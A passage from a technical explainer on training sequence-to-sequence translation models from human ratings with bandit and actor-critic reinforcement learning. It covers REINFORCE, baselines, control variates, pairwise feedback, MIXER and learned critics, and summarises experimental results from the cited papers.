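# Reinforcement learning from human feedback on sequence-to-sequence models: bandit and actor-critic training

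## What does it mean to train a text generator on human ratings?

A sequence-to-sequence model reads one sequence of words and generates another. The standard example is machine translation, where the model might read a German sentence and generate an English one. The same design works for summarisation, dialogue replies, and semantic parsing, where the output is a database query. Developers usually train these models on examples that people have written, such as sentences paired with professional translations. In training on human ratings, the model produces an output, a person scores it, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a system improves from rewards instead of correct answers. Researchers worked out much of the method on translation models between 2015 and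 2020, and reinforcement learning from human feedback has since become a common way to tune large language models.

### How a model assigns probability to a text

The translation models of that period have two parts. An encoder turns the input into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder uses them to generate the output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the decoder computes a number for every entry in its vocabulary, and a softmax function converts those numbers into probabilities that add up to one. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, write the probability of a whole translation as the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

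$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is an output of $m$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of output tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. Suppose a decoder assigns probability 0.5 to the first word of a three-word output, 0.4 to the second given the first, 0.9 to the third given both, and 0.8 to the marker that ends the sentence. The output then has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144. The model is a probability distribution over the possible outputs for an input, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy.

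The usual way to set $\theta$ is maximum-likelihood training on reference outputs, which for translation means human translations. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, give the quantity to maximise, over $S$ sentence pairs, as

$$L^{\mathrm{MLE}}(\theta) = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta\big(y_t^{(s)} \mid x^{(s)}, y_{<t}^{(s)}\big)$$

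The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each reference token contributes one term. Training raises the probability of each reference token given the ones before it.

### Two gaps in training on references

During training, the history $y_{<t}$ always comes from the reference, a procedure called teacher forcing. In actual use there is no reference, so the decoder continues from tokens it generated itself. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, call this mismatch exposure bias. Because the model trains only on correct histories, one early mistake puts it in a situation that training never covered, and errors can accumulate.

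Mixing some of the model's own words into the training histories is one way to address exposure bias, but if the reference remains the target, the next target word may not fit what the model has written. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of a model that has so far written "I took a walk" when the reference is "I took a long walk". The target is still the fifth word of the reference, so training pushes the model towards writing "walk" twice. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) still describes exposure bias in the same terms, and attributes it to how developers train these models, not to the models themselves.

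The other gap lies between the training loss and the goal. Maximum likelihood grades one token at a time, whereas readers care about the whole text, and so do the automatic metrics that researchers use in place of readers. The best known of these is BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an output shares with a reference translation. For each length $n$ from one to four it takes the precision $p_n$, the fraction of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and combines them:

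$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min\big(1,\, e^{\,1 - r/c}\big)\,(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

with $r$ the length of the reference and $c$ the length of the output. The factor in front is a brevity penalty. It lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference, which could otherwise earn high precision by leaving out anything doubtful. Scores run from 0 to 1, though papers often multiply by 100 and speak of BLEU points.

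BLEU's inventors designed it for whole test sets, and it is crude on single sentences. If the reference is "the storm passed over the capital" and the output is "the thunderstorm crossed the capital", the translation seems fine, but the two share no three-word sequence, so $p_3$ is zero and so is the whole score. Sentence-level scoring therefore uses smoothed versions of BLEU, which may, for instance, replace zero counts with a small number. Kreutzer (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, notes that the choice of smoothing affects how well the scores track human judgement. An alternative metric, TER, counts the edits that would turn the output into the reference and divides by the reference's length, so lower is better. METEOR gives credit for shared word stems and synonyms as well as exact matches. For summaries, ROUGE-2 measures how many of the reference's two-word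 sequences appear in the output.

BLEU is not differentiable, so ordinary gradient training cannot optimise it directly. Ranzato and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. They sampled an output from the model, computed its BLEU or ROUGE score, and used that score as the reward. This addresses both gaps, because the histories now come from the model and the score covers the whole output. *Bridging the Gap between Training and Inference for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) mentions another reason, that a sentence-level metric leaves the model some flexibility in wording.

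However, the reward in this scheme comes from a reference, so anyone who has references can work on both gaps without human ratings. The main reason to use ratings is cost.

### What a rating costs and what it leaves out

Nguyen and colleagues point out that a bilingual reader can grade a translation much faster than they could write one. People with less expertise can also give feedback, and not all of them need to be bilingual. Facebook, for example, put a five-star scale under its machine translations. Kreutzer argues that ordinary users can often judge whether an output makes sense or served their purpose, even if they could not have translated the text themselves. A website can also infer something about quality from what visitors do with a translated page, without asking them anything. For a language or specialised domain with few reference translations, such feedback may be the only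 practical source of supervision.

A model trained on ratings gets less information than one trained on correct outputs. A two-star rating doesn't show where the mistake is or supply a better version. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, say that nobody should expect such feedback to beat training on correct outputs. They ask how well a system can do when correct outputs are unavailable.

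### The bandit protocol

The name for this sort of signal is bandit feedback, after the gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and sees the payout only of the one he pulls. Online advertising has the same structure: a site finds out whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it displayed, and nothing about the ones it held back. Bandit structured prediction carries the idea over to outputs with internal structure, such as sentences or parse trees. It runs as a loop:

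1. An input arrives.
2. The model outputs one sequence.
3. A score for that sequence comes back.

The algorithm then updates the parameters before the next input arrives. The update typically uses a policy gradient, which raises the probability of sampled outputs in proportion to their reward. In step 2 the model normally samples from its distribution instead of always giving the most probable output. A learner needs some exploration and some exploitation. It explores when the distribution is flat, because the samples vary a lot, and exploits when the distribution is peaked, because it mostly repeats outputs that already have high probability.

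A gambler might choose among ten slot machines, but a 20-token translation from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000²⁰ possible outputs, or roughly 10⁹⁴, and only one of them gets a score. Almost all possible outputs are gibberish, so a model with random parameters would sample gibberish and have very little to learn from. Ranzato and colleagues call learning from such a start extremely difficult.

Researchers therefore give the model a warm start, training it on whatever references they have before they introduce ratings. Kreutzer and colleagues trained a French-to-English model on 1.6 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament, then used feedback alone to adapt it to news commentary and to TED talks. Earlier linear models had managed without a warm start on simpler tasks, such as optical character recognition (reading letters from images). Neural translation models needed one, so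 in practice ratings refine a model that already translates tolerably well.

### One action or many

In reinforcement learning, an action is a choice the system makes, and a state is the situation in which it chooses. It is not obvious what should count as an action when the output is a sentence.

Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, treat the whole output as one action. Given an input as context, the model picks one structure out of exponentially many and receives a loss, which is a negative reward. The episode then ends, so the problem has a single state. Nguyen and colleagues instead treat each token as an action, chosen from the vocabulary. The state is the decoder's internal vector after the tokens so far, and the reward arrives only after the last token. This makes it necessary to work out how much each token contributed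 to the reward, a problem called credit assignment. One way to address it is to use a critic, a second model that predicts the eventual reward from a partial output.

The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so an algorithm that rewards the whole output in effect applies the same reward to every token. Treating the output as one action therefore differs from treating each token as an action only when the training method treats tokens unequally, for example by using a critic, rewards for individual tokens, or a discount factor that shrinks the reward for earlier choices.

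People who tune large language models have the same disagreement. *Back to Basics* (2024) favours treating the whole output as a single action. It argues that the token-level problem reduces to a bandit problem, because each new token is predictably added to the end of the text and the meaningful reward comes only at the end. It cites the 2017 translation work for this step. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) prefers tokens as actions and argues that a policy over whole sentences does not capture token-by-token generation. That objection looks weak, since the product formula makes any token-by-token model a distribution over whole sentences. The paper's main argument is better. Token-level actions leave room for token-level rewards, which a single score for the sentence does not provide.

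At least one paper has compared the two views experimentally. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) trained language models for positive sentiment on film-review data, once with no discount, which it treats as equivalent to the bandit setting, and once with a discount factor of 0.95. At 0.95, a token chosen 20 steps before the end receives about 36% of the final reward. Sentiment scores were about the same, but training without a discount produced noticeably less natural text. This comparison covers only one task, and the paper claims only that discounting is "at least sometimes more effective". Both views remain in use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes both and observes that the reward scores the entire response even under the token-level view, which weakens the usual reason to discount.

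### Where the scores come from

In the loop above, the model learns online, updating as the scores come in. Companies have good reason not to try this on live users. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, warn that some users submit hostile or unrepresentative feedback, and that a misread score can make the deployed model worse. They cite the chatbot Tay as an example. Offline learning is safer because the deployed system only logs inputs, outputs and ratings, and developers train on the log later. By then, the model being trained may differ from the one that produced the outputs, which makes learning harder.

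Researchers studying online learning have mostly simulated the rater. They take data with reference translations, hide the references from the model, and score each output by comparing it with the hidden reference. Simulated feedback is cheap and repeatable, but it is also easier to learn from than human ratings. Nguyen and colleagues object that earlier bandit experiments assumed a score identical to the one the system must optimise, whereas human raters disagree with each other, use coarse scales, and may dislike everything they see.

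The first translation experiments, which Sokolov and colleagues presented in 2015, were simulations of this kind with a linear model. An existing French-to-English system proposed up to 5,000 translations for each sentence, and the algorithm adjusted 15 feature weights to rank them better for news commentary, using only the BLEU score of one sampled translation at a time. BLEU on the test set rose from 0.2579 to 0.2705. A system tuned on news references reached 0.2854, so the bandit learner achieved a little under half of that system's improvement. Training took 100 passes over 43,194 sentences, which required about 4.3 million scores, more than any group of human raters would supply.

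Neural models followed in 2017. Kreutzer and colleagues reported gains of up to 5.89 BLEU points from simulated feedback, and Nguyen and colleagues added a critic and simulated the noise of human raters. By 2019 and 2020, other groups were using human preferences between pairs of outputs to train language models and summarisers. They generally trained a separate reward model on these preferences and used it to score new outputs. In today's chat systems, a prompt replaces the source sentence and a response replaces the translation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes their training in both of the earlier ways, as a bandit problem over whole responses and as a sequence of choices over tokens.

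## How can a model learn from one score for a whole output?

A score for a whole output does not show which tokens were responsible for it, and it is not differentiable with respect to the model's parameters. Policy-gradient methods instead differentiate the probability that the model gave to the output and combine that derivative with the score.

### The gradient of expected reward

The goal is to raise the expected reward, the average score that the model would receive for an input $x$ if it sampled outputs indefinitely:

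$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

The reward $r(y)$ of a given output does not depend on the parameters $\theta$, so the gradient acts only on the probabilities:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This form is no use to a bandit learner, since it requires the reward of every possible output. The remedy is to multiply and divide each term by $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. By the chain rule, $\nabla p / p = \nabla \log p$, which gives

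$$\nabla J = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The sum is now an average over outputs that the model itself would sample. One sampled output $\tilde{y}$ and its score are therefore enough for an estimate:

$$s = r(\tilde{y})\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)$$

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the true gradient on average, although any single estimate may be far off. Ronald Williams published the method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. It needs only one number for the sampled output, so the reward can be a star rating, a click or a BLEU score.

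Because the log-probability of an output is a sum over its tokens, $s$ is the supervised gradient with the model's own output in place of the reference, multiplied by the score. Kreutzer notes that, with scores from 0 to 1, the update is the same as in supervised training if the model samples the reference and scores 1, and there is no update if the score is 0. The model therefore learns nothing from the outputs that a rater likes least.

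### The neural bandit algorithm

Kreutzer and colleagues built their 2017 algorithm for translation models on this estimate. It runs the bandit loop from a warm-started model. Once the score for the sampled translation $\tilde{y}_k$ of input $x_k$ comes back, the algorithm updates the parameters with step size $\gamma_k$:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \gamma_k\, r(\tilde{y}_k)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tilde{y}_k \mid x_k)$$

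After the last input, the procedure keeps whichever saved version of the model does best on held-out data. To compare versions, the experimenters used 1,000 news sentences or 2,000 sentences from TED talks, all with reference translations, and tuned the step size on the same sentences. The learner receives only scores, but anyone repeating the procedure would still need a small set of reference translations in the new domain.

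The size of an update depends on how probable the sampled output was. Researchers call the raw numbers that enter the softmax function logits. If the model samples option $j$, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to the logit $o_k$ of option $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_j}{\partial o_k} = \mathbb{1}[k = j] - p_k$$

where $\mathbb{1}[k=j]$ is 1 if $k$ and $j$ are the same option and 0 otherwise. A token with probability 0.99 moves its own logit by only 0.01 times the reward, whereas a token with probability 0.01 moves its own by 0.99 times the reward. As Kreutzer observes, the largest improvements come from improbable outputs that turn out to be good. A warm-started model rarely samples such outputs, because it has already concentrated its probability on a few candidates. This is the price of starting from a competent model, and the reason why exploration still matters afterwards.

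### A worked example

Suppose a model can produce only three outputs for some input. Output A has probability 0.6 and reward 0.5, B has probability 0.3 and reward 0.8, and C has probability 0.1 and reward 0.1. The expected reward is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55.

A is the model's favourite, but its reward is slightly below average, so the model would do better if it chose A less often. The exact gradient for A's logit is A's probability times the difference between its reward and the average, or 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.55) = −0.03. A learner that samples one output at a time gets one of three estimates of this number:

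| Sampled output | Probability | Reward | Estimate for A's logit | Estimate after subtracting 0.55 from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.48 | −0.15 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.06 | +0.27 |

With the raw rewards, sampling A raises A's logit even though A is a below-average choice, and this happens six times out of ten. A's logit falls in the long run only because sampling B lowers it by more than twice as much. The estimates average −0.03, but their variance is about 0.093, which gives a standard deviation of 0.30, ten times the size of the quantity being estimated.

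Subtracting the expected reward of 0.55 changes the sign of the estimate for A, so sampling A now lowers its logit. Sampling C raises A's logit, because C is much worse than average and A gains some of the probability that C loses. The mean is still −0.03, but the variance falls to about 0.013, so the learner would need about a seventh as many samples to estimate the gradient with the same precision.

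### Baselines and control variates

The number that a learner subtracts from the reward is a baseline. Any constant $b$ leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all outputs always add up to one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, b\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The argument holds as long as $b$ does not depend on the output the model has just sampled. Kreutzer and colleagues use the running average of all rewards so far, including the current one. This strictly breaks the condition, but the only effect is to multiply the $k$-th gradient by $1 - 1/k$, which soon gets close to 1.

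Developers sometimes choose a baseline unintentionally when they decide whether to maximise sentence-level BLEU or minimise $1 - \mathrm{BLEU}$. Both objectives rank translations identically, but minimising $1 - \mathrm{BLEU}$ is the same as maximising $\mathrm{BLEU} - 1$, which is BLEU with a baseline of 1. Training then lowers the probability of every imperfect sample, and the worst samples cause the largest updates. In the three-output example, a baseline of 1 gives a variance of about 0.057, which is lower than with no baseline but four times as high as with a baseline of 0.55. Kreutzer found that the reward version worked better for neural models and the loss version for linear ones.

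A baseline is one case of a control variate, a more general device from simulation. Let $X$ be a noisy estimate whose mean is wanted, and let $Y$ be another quantity that varies along with $X$ and whose mean is known. When $Y$ comes out above its mean, $X$ is probably too high as well, so it makes sense to correct $X$ by some multiple $c$ of the excess:

$$X - c\,(Y - \mathbb{E}[Y])$$

The correction has mean zero, so the corrected estimate has the same mean as $X$. Its variance is

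$$\mathrm{Var}(X) + c^2\, \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2c\, \mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives the best coefficient, $c^* = \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. For REINFORCE, $X$ is the gradient estimate $s$. A natural choice for $Y$ is the score function, which is the gradient of the log-probability without the reward and has mean zero. In the example, the covariance for A's logit is 0.138 and the variance of $Y$ is 0.24, so the best coefficient is 0.575. Using this instead of the expected reward, 0.55, lowers the variance only from 0.0134 to 0.0132. The average reward is nearly the best constant here, and a running average is much simpler to maintain than a separate covariance for every parameter.

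The 2017 paper by Kreutzer and colleagues misprints the optimal coefficient as $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)/\mathrm{Var}(X)$, which does not follow from the paper's own variance formula. Kreutzer repeats the misprint in her 2020 thesis. Implementing the misprinted formula can increase the variance. In the three-output example, it gives a coefficient of 1.49 and a variance of 0.214, more than double the variance with no correction.

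A single running average also ignores the input, whatever its coefficient. Translations of short, simple sentences tend to get high scores, so a mediocre translation of an easy sentence may score above the average and become more probable, while the best available translation of a hard sentence may score below it and become less probable. Leave-one-out and group baselines address this by comparing an output with other outputs for the same input, but they require more than one score per input.

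### Learning from comparisons

REINFORCE needs a number for each output. Kreutzer and colleagues also designed a version for raters who see two translations of the same sentence and choose the better one. The model samples a pair $(y_i, y_j)$ in which $y_i$ is meant to be the better member. With binary feedback, the reward $\Delta(y_i, y_j)$ is 1 if the rater agrees and 0 otherwise. With continuous feedback, it depends on the difference between the two scores. The gradient estimate has the same shape as before:

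$$s = \Delta(y_i, y_j)\, \big(\nabla \log p^{+}_\theta(y_i \mid x) + \nabla \log p^{-}_\theta(y_j \mid x)\big)$$

Here $p^{+}$ is the model's usual distribution, and $p^{-}$ is the softmax of the negated logits, which ranks the outputs in the opposite order. In the three-output example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would become about 0.11, 0.22 and 0.67. Raising the probability of $y_j$ under $p^{-}$ lowers it under $p^{+}$, so the update favours the preferred translation over the other one.

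For the linear models of earlier work, reversing the weights ranks all translations from worst to best. A neural decoder chooses one word at a time, and if it draws every word from $p^{-}$, the result is neither fluent nor related to the source sentence. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore pick one random position in the second translation, draw that word from $p^{-}$, and draw all the others from $p^{+}$. They report that the perturbed translations remain relatively fluent.

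The method is approximate because the sampling probabilities at each position depend on the model's greedy output (the sequence it gets by always taking the most probable word), not on the words just sampled. Kreutzer acknowledges that the resulting pair probabilities do not form a proper distribution, so the proof that REINFORCE is unbiased does not carry over directly. The comparisons may also teach the model little in practice. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, $p^{-}$ gives almost all of its probability to words that are already very unlikely under the model. The second translation will therefore usually contain one absurd word, and a rater's preference for the first will add little to what the model has already learned.

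Kreutzer and colleagues also expected pairs to reduce variance. If two estimates tend to err in opposite directions, their average is less noisy than the average of two independent estimates. Statisticians call these antithetic variates. Reversing the softmax can produce them, though Kreutzer and colleagues claim the effect only "under certain assumptions".

### Methods that use several scores or references

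Much of the difficulty so far comes from having one score per input. Minimum risk training, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought to neural translation, does not have this restriction. Its objective is the expected loss, where the loss $\ell(y')$ might be one minus the BLEU score of $y'$ against the reference. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) gives the same definition and the same workaround for the enormous number of possible translations, which is to compute the expectation over a small set $C$ of candidates:

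$$R(\theta) = \sum_{y' \in C} Q(y')\, \ell(y'), \qquad Q(y') = \frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'' \in C} p_\theta(y'' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

The distribution $Q$ rescales the candidates' probabilities so that they add up to one, and the exponent $\alpha$ controls how much more weight probable candidates get. A translation system in *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) used 20 samples per sentence and $\alpha$ = 0.005. With an exponent this small, a candidate that is a million times as probable as another gets only about 7% more weight.

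Differentiating the objective shows why several scores help:

$$\nabla R = \alpha \sum_{y' \in C} Q(y')\, \big(\ell(y') - \bar{\ell}\,\big)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the weighted average loss of the candidates. The formula contains a baseline that nobody had to add, and it is specific to the sentence. A translation of a hard sentence competes only with other translations of that sentence. However, the method needs a score for every candidate. That costs almost nothing if a computer compares the candidates with a reference, but human raters would have to judge 20 translations of each sentence.

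Ranzato and colleagues kept to one sample per input and used references in a different way. Their method, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), begins with the usual warm start, without which plain REINFORCE never converged in a reasonable time. It then applies REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each output, while the earlier words continue to receive supervised training on the reference. After some passes over the data, it extends REINFORCE to another two or three words, and it repeats this until REINFORCE covers the whole sequence. This gradually trains the model on its own words, starting at the end of the sentence, where a poor choice can do the least damage.

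MIXER also uses a more refined baseline than a running average. At each position, a linear regression predicts the final reward from the decoder's internal state, and the update raises the probability of the sampled word if the actual reward exceeds the prediction. Ranzato and colleagues do not train the decoder on the regression's errors, to avoid feedback loops between the two.

On German-to-English TED subtitles, MIXER scored 20.73 BLEU, compared with 17.74 for supervised training. On news headlines, it raised ROUGE-2 from 13.01 to 16.22. The reward may not account for all of the translation gain, because mixing the model's own words into the training histories, with no reward for the whole sequence, reached 20.12. On headlines, the same mixing did worse than plain supervised training, so the reward for the whole sequence seems to have mattered more there.

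In the headline-generation experiments, the result also depended closely on the choice of reward. A MIXER model trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 BLEU, below the supervised model's 8.16, while one trained on BLEU scored 9.32.

MIXER uses references as targets for the early words and to compute the reward. A developer who has only ratings can use its supervised warm start and baseline, but not its gradual shift from supervised to reinforcement learning.

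### Adapting a parliamentary translator to news and talks

In 2017, Kreutzer and colleagues tested how much a neural translation model could improve from single scores, without references as training targets. They took a French-to-English model trained on European Parliament proceedings (the Europarl corpus) and trained it further on either 40,000 sentences of news commentary or 153,000 sentences from TED talks. They simulated the scores with GLEU, a metric related to BLEU. GLEU is the smaller of two shares, the share of the output's word sequences that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's word sequences that occur in the output. An output that leaves things out therefore scores badly without a separate brevity penalty.

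The researchers also trained a comparison model by continuing supervised training on the references. Its scores indicate roughly how much a model with full information could gain from the new data. The table gives BLEU scores for models that split rare words into smaller pieces. The bandit results are averages of two runs, and the supervised TED figure comes from Kreutzer.

| Training in the new domain | News | TED talks | Europarl, after news training | Europarl, after TED training |
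|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.20 | 24.35 | 31.81 | 31.81 |
| Single scores, no baseline | 30.09 | 28.54 | 30.09 | 30.03 |
| Single scores, average-reward baseline | 31.28 | 30.24 | 29.88 | 29.84 |
| Pairwise, continuous feedback | 28.99 | 24.59 | 30.91 | 31.79 |
| Supervised, on references | 33.31 | 36.23 | 27.14 | 23.39 |

On news, training on single scores improved the model by 2.89 BLEU points without a baseline and by 4.08 with one. The larger gain is about two thirds of the gain from supervised tuning. On TED talks, the best gain was 5.89 points, about half of the supervised gain. These improvements are large for such limited feedback, though researchers dispute whether gains of this kind come from the reward at all. Linear models had gained much less on the same news task, where the best bandit method with a comparable decoder added 0.82 points.

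Adding the baseline raised scores by 1.19 points on news and 1.70 on TED talks. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that control variates such as this baseline improve generalisation as well as speed, because smaller gradients make training less sensitive to individual examples. The higher scores on unseen text are consistent with this, but a learner that optimised the reward better would also score higher.

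The score-function control variate hardly helped, scoring 30.20 on news and 28.51 on TED talks. This is surprising because, with the right coefficient, it should have nearly the same effect as the average reward. Noise from estimating a separate coefficient for each parameter may be the reason. An error in the code is another possible cause, since the published formula for the running estimate has $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ in the denominator. The published results are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

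#### Pairwise training was quick but limited

Pairwise training reached its best news result, a gain of 1.79 points, after about 8,000 sentences. The single-score learner without a baseline took 543,000 to reach its own best. Kreutzer and colleagues present this as a speed-up of one to two orders of magnitude. The comparison can also be read less favourably, because the counts show when held-out performance stopped improving, and pairwise training stopped improving at a much lower level. Without the single-score learner's result at 8,000 sentences, we can't tell which method makes better use of a small number of judgements.

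On TED talks, pairwise learning gained at most 0.26 points, which was not significant, and it needed a step size a hundred times smaller than learning from single scores. Pairwise learning had done better in the linear experiments, where Kreutzer reports gains of 0.82 points for pairwise learning and 0.16 for single scores with one type of decoder, and 1.57 and 1.01 with another. The difference between model families suggests that the improvised second sample caused the weak result on TED talks, rather than the use of comparisons.

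#### The models forgot less of the old domain

Supervised tuning on news lowered the model's score on parliamentary text by 4.67 BLEU points, and tuning on TED talks lowered it by 8.42. The bandit learners with a baseline lost just under 2 points in each case. They also gained less on the new domains, so some of the difference may only mean that they moved less far from the original model. But they lost less per point gained too, at 0.47 points on news compared with 0.76 for supervised tuning, and 0.33 on TED talks compared with 0.71. The step size chosen for learning from single scores was a tenth of the one for supervised training, which may have contributed. REINFORCE also trains on the model's own samples, so it mostly shifts probability among translations that were already likely under the model.

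#### How many scores did it take?

Kreutzer and colleagues allowed up to 20 passes over the training sentences. The best news model used about 755,000 scores for 40,000 sentences, or roughly 19 per sentence. The model sampled a new translation on each pass, so over time it received scores for many translations of the same sentence, one at a time. Human raters could not in practice score each sentence this many times. The TED models needed only about five passes, but they trained on more sentences, so they also used over 700,000 scores.

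### Scoring each sentence once

A competition at the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation ruled out repeated passes over the data. A service hosted by Amazon sent out more than a million German product descriptions, each only once. It accepted one English translation for each description and returned the translation's sentence-level BLEU score before sending the next. Kreutzer and her co-organisers ranked systems by their total score over all the descriptions, so poor translations produced while exploring hurt a system's ranking. To limit this effect, their neural learners gradually sharpened their output distribution and reduced their step size.

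A neural model that did not learn during the competition collected a total of 222,066. The same kind of model with plain REINFORCE updates collected 237,663, about 7% more. With an average-reward baseline, it collected only 212,703, less than the model that did not learn. The baseline had helped in the domain-adaptation experiment, but it did not help here, where each sentence came only once. One possible reason is that the earlier learners needed many passes to benefit fully from the baseline. Product descriptions also differ greatly in how closely their references follow the source, so one average for all inputs is a poor baseline.

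The 7% is also small compared with what was possible. A model with supervised training on the product descriptions' reference translations would have collected 780,580, so plain REINFORCE closed about 3% of the gap. A University of Maryland team had the highest total among the competing systems, 248,333, with a system that did not learn from the scores. The team had selected sentences similar to the incoming German text from ordinary training data and retrained the model on them beforehand. On a fixed set of held-out descriptions, the plain REINFORCE learner caught up with static systems on average sentence-level BLEU, the measure it trained on. The static systems stayed ahead throughout on BLEU for the whole set, which Kreutzer attributes to the mismatch between the training reward and the evaluation.

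## What does a learned critic add?

An average-reward baseline subtracts the same number from the reward for every input and every token. A critic predicts the reward from the input and the tokens written so far, so its baseline can vary by sentence and position. Unlike an average, it can also estimate which words raised or lowered the score. Researchers still disagree about whether these benefits justify training a second model.

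### The value of an unfinished output

Suppose a model has written the tokens $y_{<t}$ and is about to choose the next one. Three quantities describe its prospects:

$$V(y_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y) \mid y_{<t}\big], \qquad Q(y_{<t}, a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y) \mid y_{<t},\, y_t = a\big], \qquad A(y_{<t}, a) = Q(y_{<t}, a) - V(y_{<t})$$

The value $V$ is the average final reward if the model completes the output by sampling from its own distribution. $Q$ is the same average when the next token is $a$. The advantage $A = Q - V$ measures how much better token $a$ is than the model's average choice at that point. If the model gives "capital" probability 0.7 and "city" probability 0.3, and their $Q$ values are 0.6 and 0.2, then $V$ is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. The advantage of "capital" is +0.12 and that of "city" is −0.28.

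The gradient of expected reward has an exact form in terms of $Q$:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} \sum_{a} Q(y_{<t}, a)\, \nabla p_\theta(a \mid y_{<t}, x)\Big]$$

REINFORCE approximates the inner sum with the one token it sampled, and that token's $Q$ value with the final reward. If a critic can predict $Q$, the learner can compute the whole inner sum, so even tokens it did not sample become more or less probable. This reduces the variance considerably. However, the critic's predictions are never exactly right, and its errors directly affect the gradient.

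### A critic that reads the reference

*An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) trains a translation model, called the actor, with a learned critic, which is another encoder-decoder. The critic's encoder reads the reference translation. Its decoder reads the actor's words one at a time and, at each step, predicts a Q value for every word in the vocabulary. The critic can use the reference because only the actor is needed after training.

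The reference also makes it possible to reward each word separately. The reward for a word is the change in the partial translation's BLEU score when the actor adds it:

$$r_t = R(y_{1 \ldots t}) - R(y_{1 \ldots t-1})$$

These rewards add up to the score of the whole translation, and $Q$ now counts only the reward still to come. One round of training goes as follows:

1. A delayed copy of the actor, $p'$, samples a translation, and each word receives its reward.
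2. A delayed copy of the critic, $Q'$, helps to compute a target for each word, $q_t = r_t + \sum_a p'(a \mid y_{1 \ldots t})\, Q'(y_{1 \ldots t}, a)$.
3. The critic moves its prediction for each sampled word towards $q_t$.
4. The actor updates the probability of every word at every position, using the critic's Q values in the gradient formula.
5. Both delayed copies move a small fraction of the way towards the current actor and critic.

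The target in step 2 combines one observed reward with the critic's own estimate of the rewards that will follow. This is temporal-difference learning, and using a model's own predictions as targets is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapped targets vary less than the actual later rewards of the sampled translation. But a critic that learns from its own predictions can become less accurate, and the delayed copies slow this feedback loop.

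The actor rarely samples improbable words, so the critic gets almost no evidence about them and sometimes predicts very high values for them. Because step 4 sums over the whole vocabulary, such an error can make the actor favour an absurd word. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the critic's loss, proportional to $\sum_a \big(Q(y_{<t},a) - \bar{Q}\big)^2$, where $\bar{Q}$ is the mean prediction over the vocabulary. The penalty pulls all predictions towards their mean, but predictions for frequently sampled words can still differ from it because the critic has enough evidence about those words.

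Both models need a warm start. The actor first trains on references, and the critic then trains on samples from the frozen actor before the two learn together. Bahdanau and colleagues tested most of the other parts by removing them one at a time, on German-to-English TED subtitles:

| Version | Best validation BLEU in ten passes |
|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 23.16 |
| No delayed actor | 22.88 |
| Score only at the end | 22.61 |
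| No penalty on spread-out values | 20.55 |
| No temporal-difference targets | 16.36 |
| No delayed critic | 8.14 |

The trained critic's predictions often make sense. In one example, the actor wrote "one of them i want to tell", where the reference has "talk about" instead of "tell". The critic gave "talk" the highest value at that position.

### What the 2016 critic achieved

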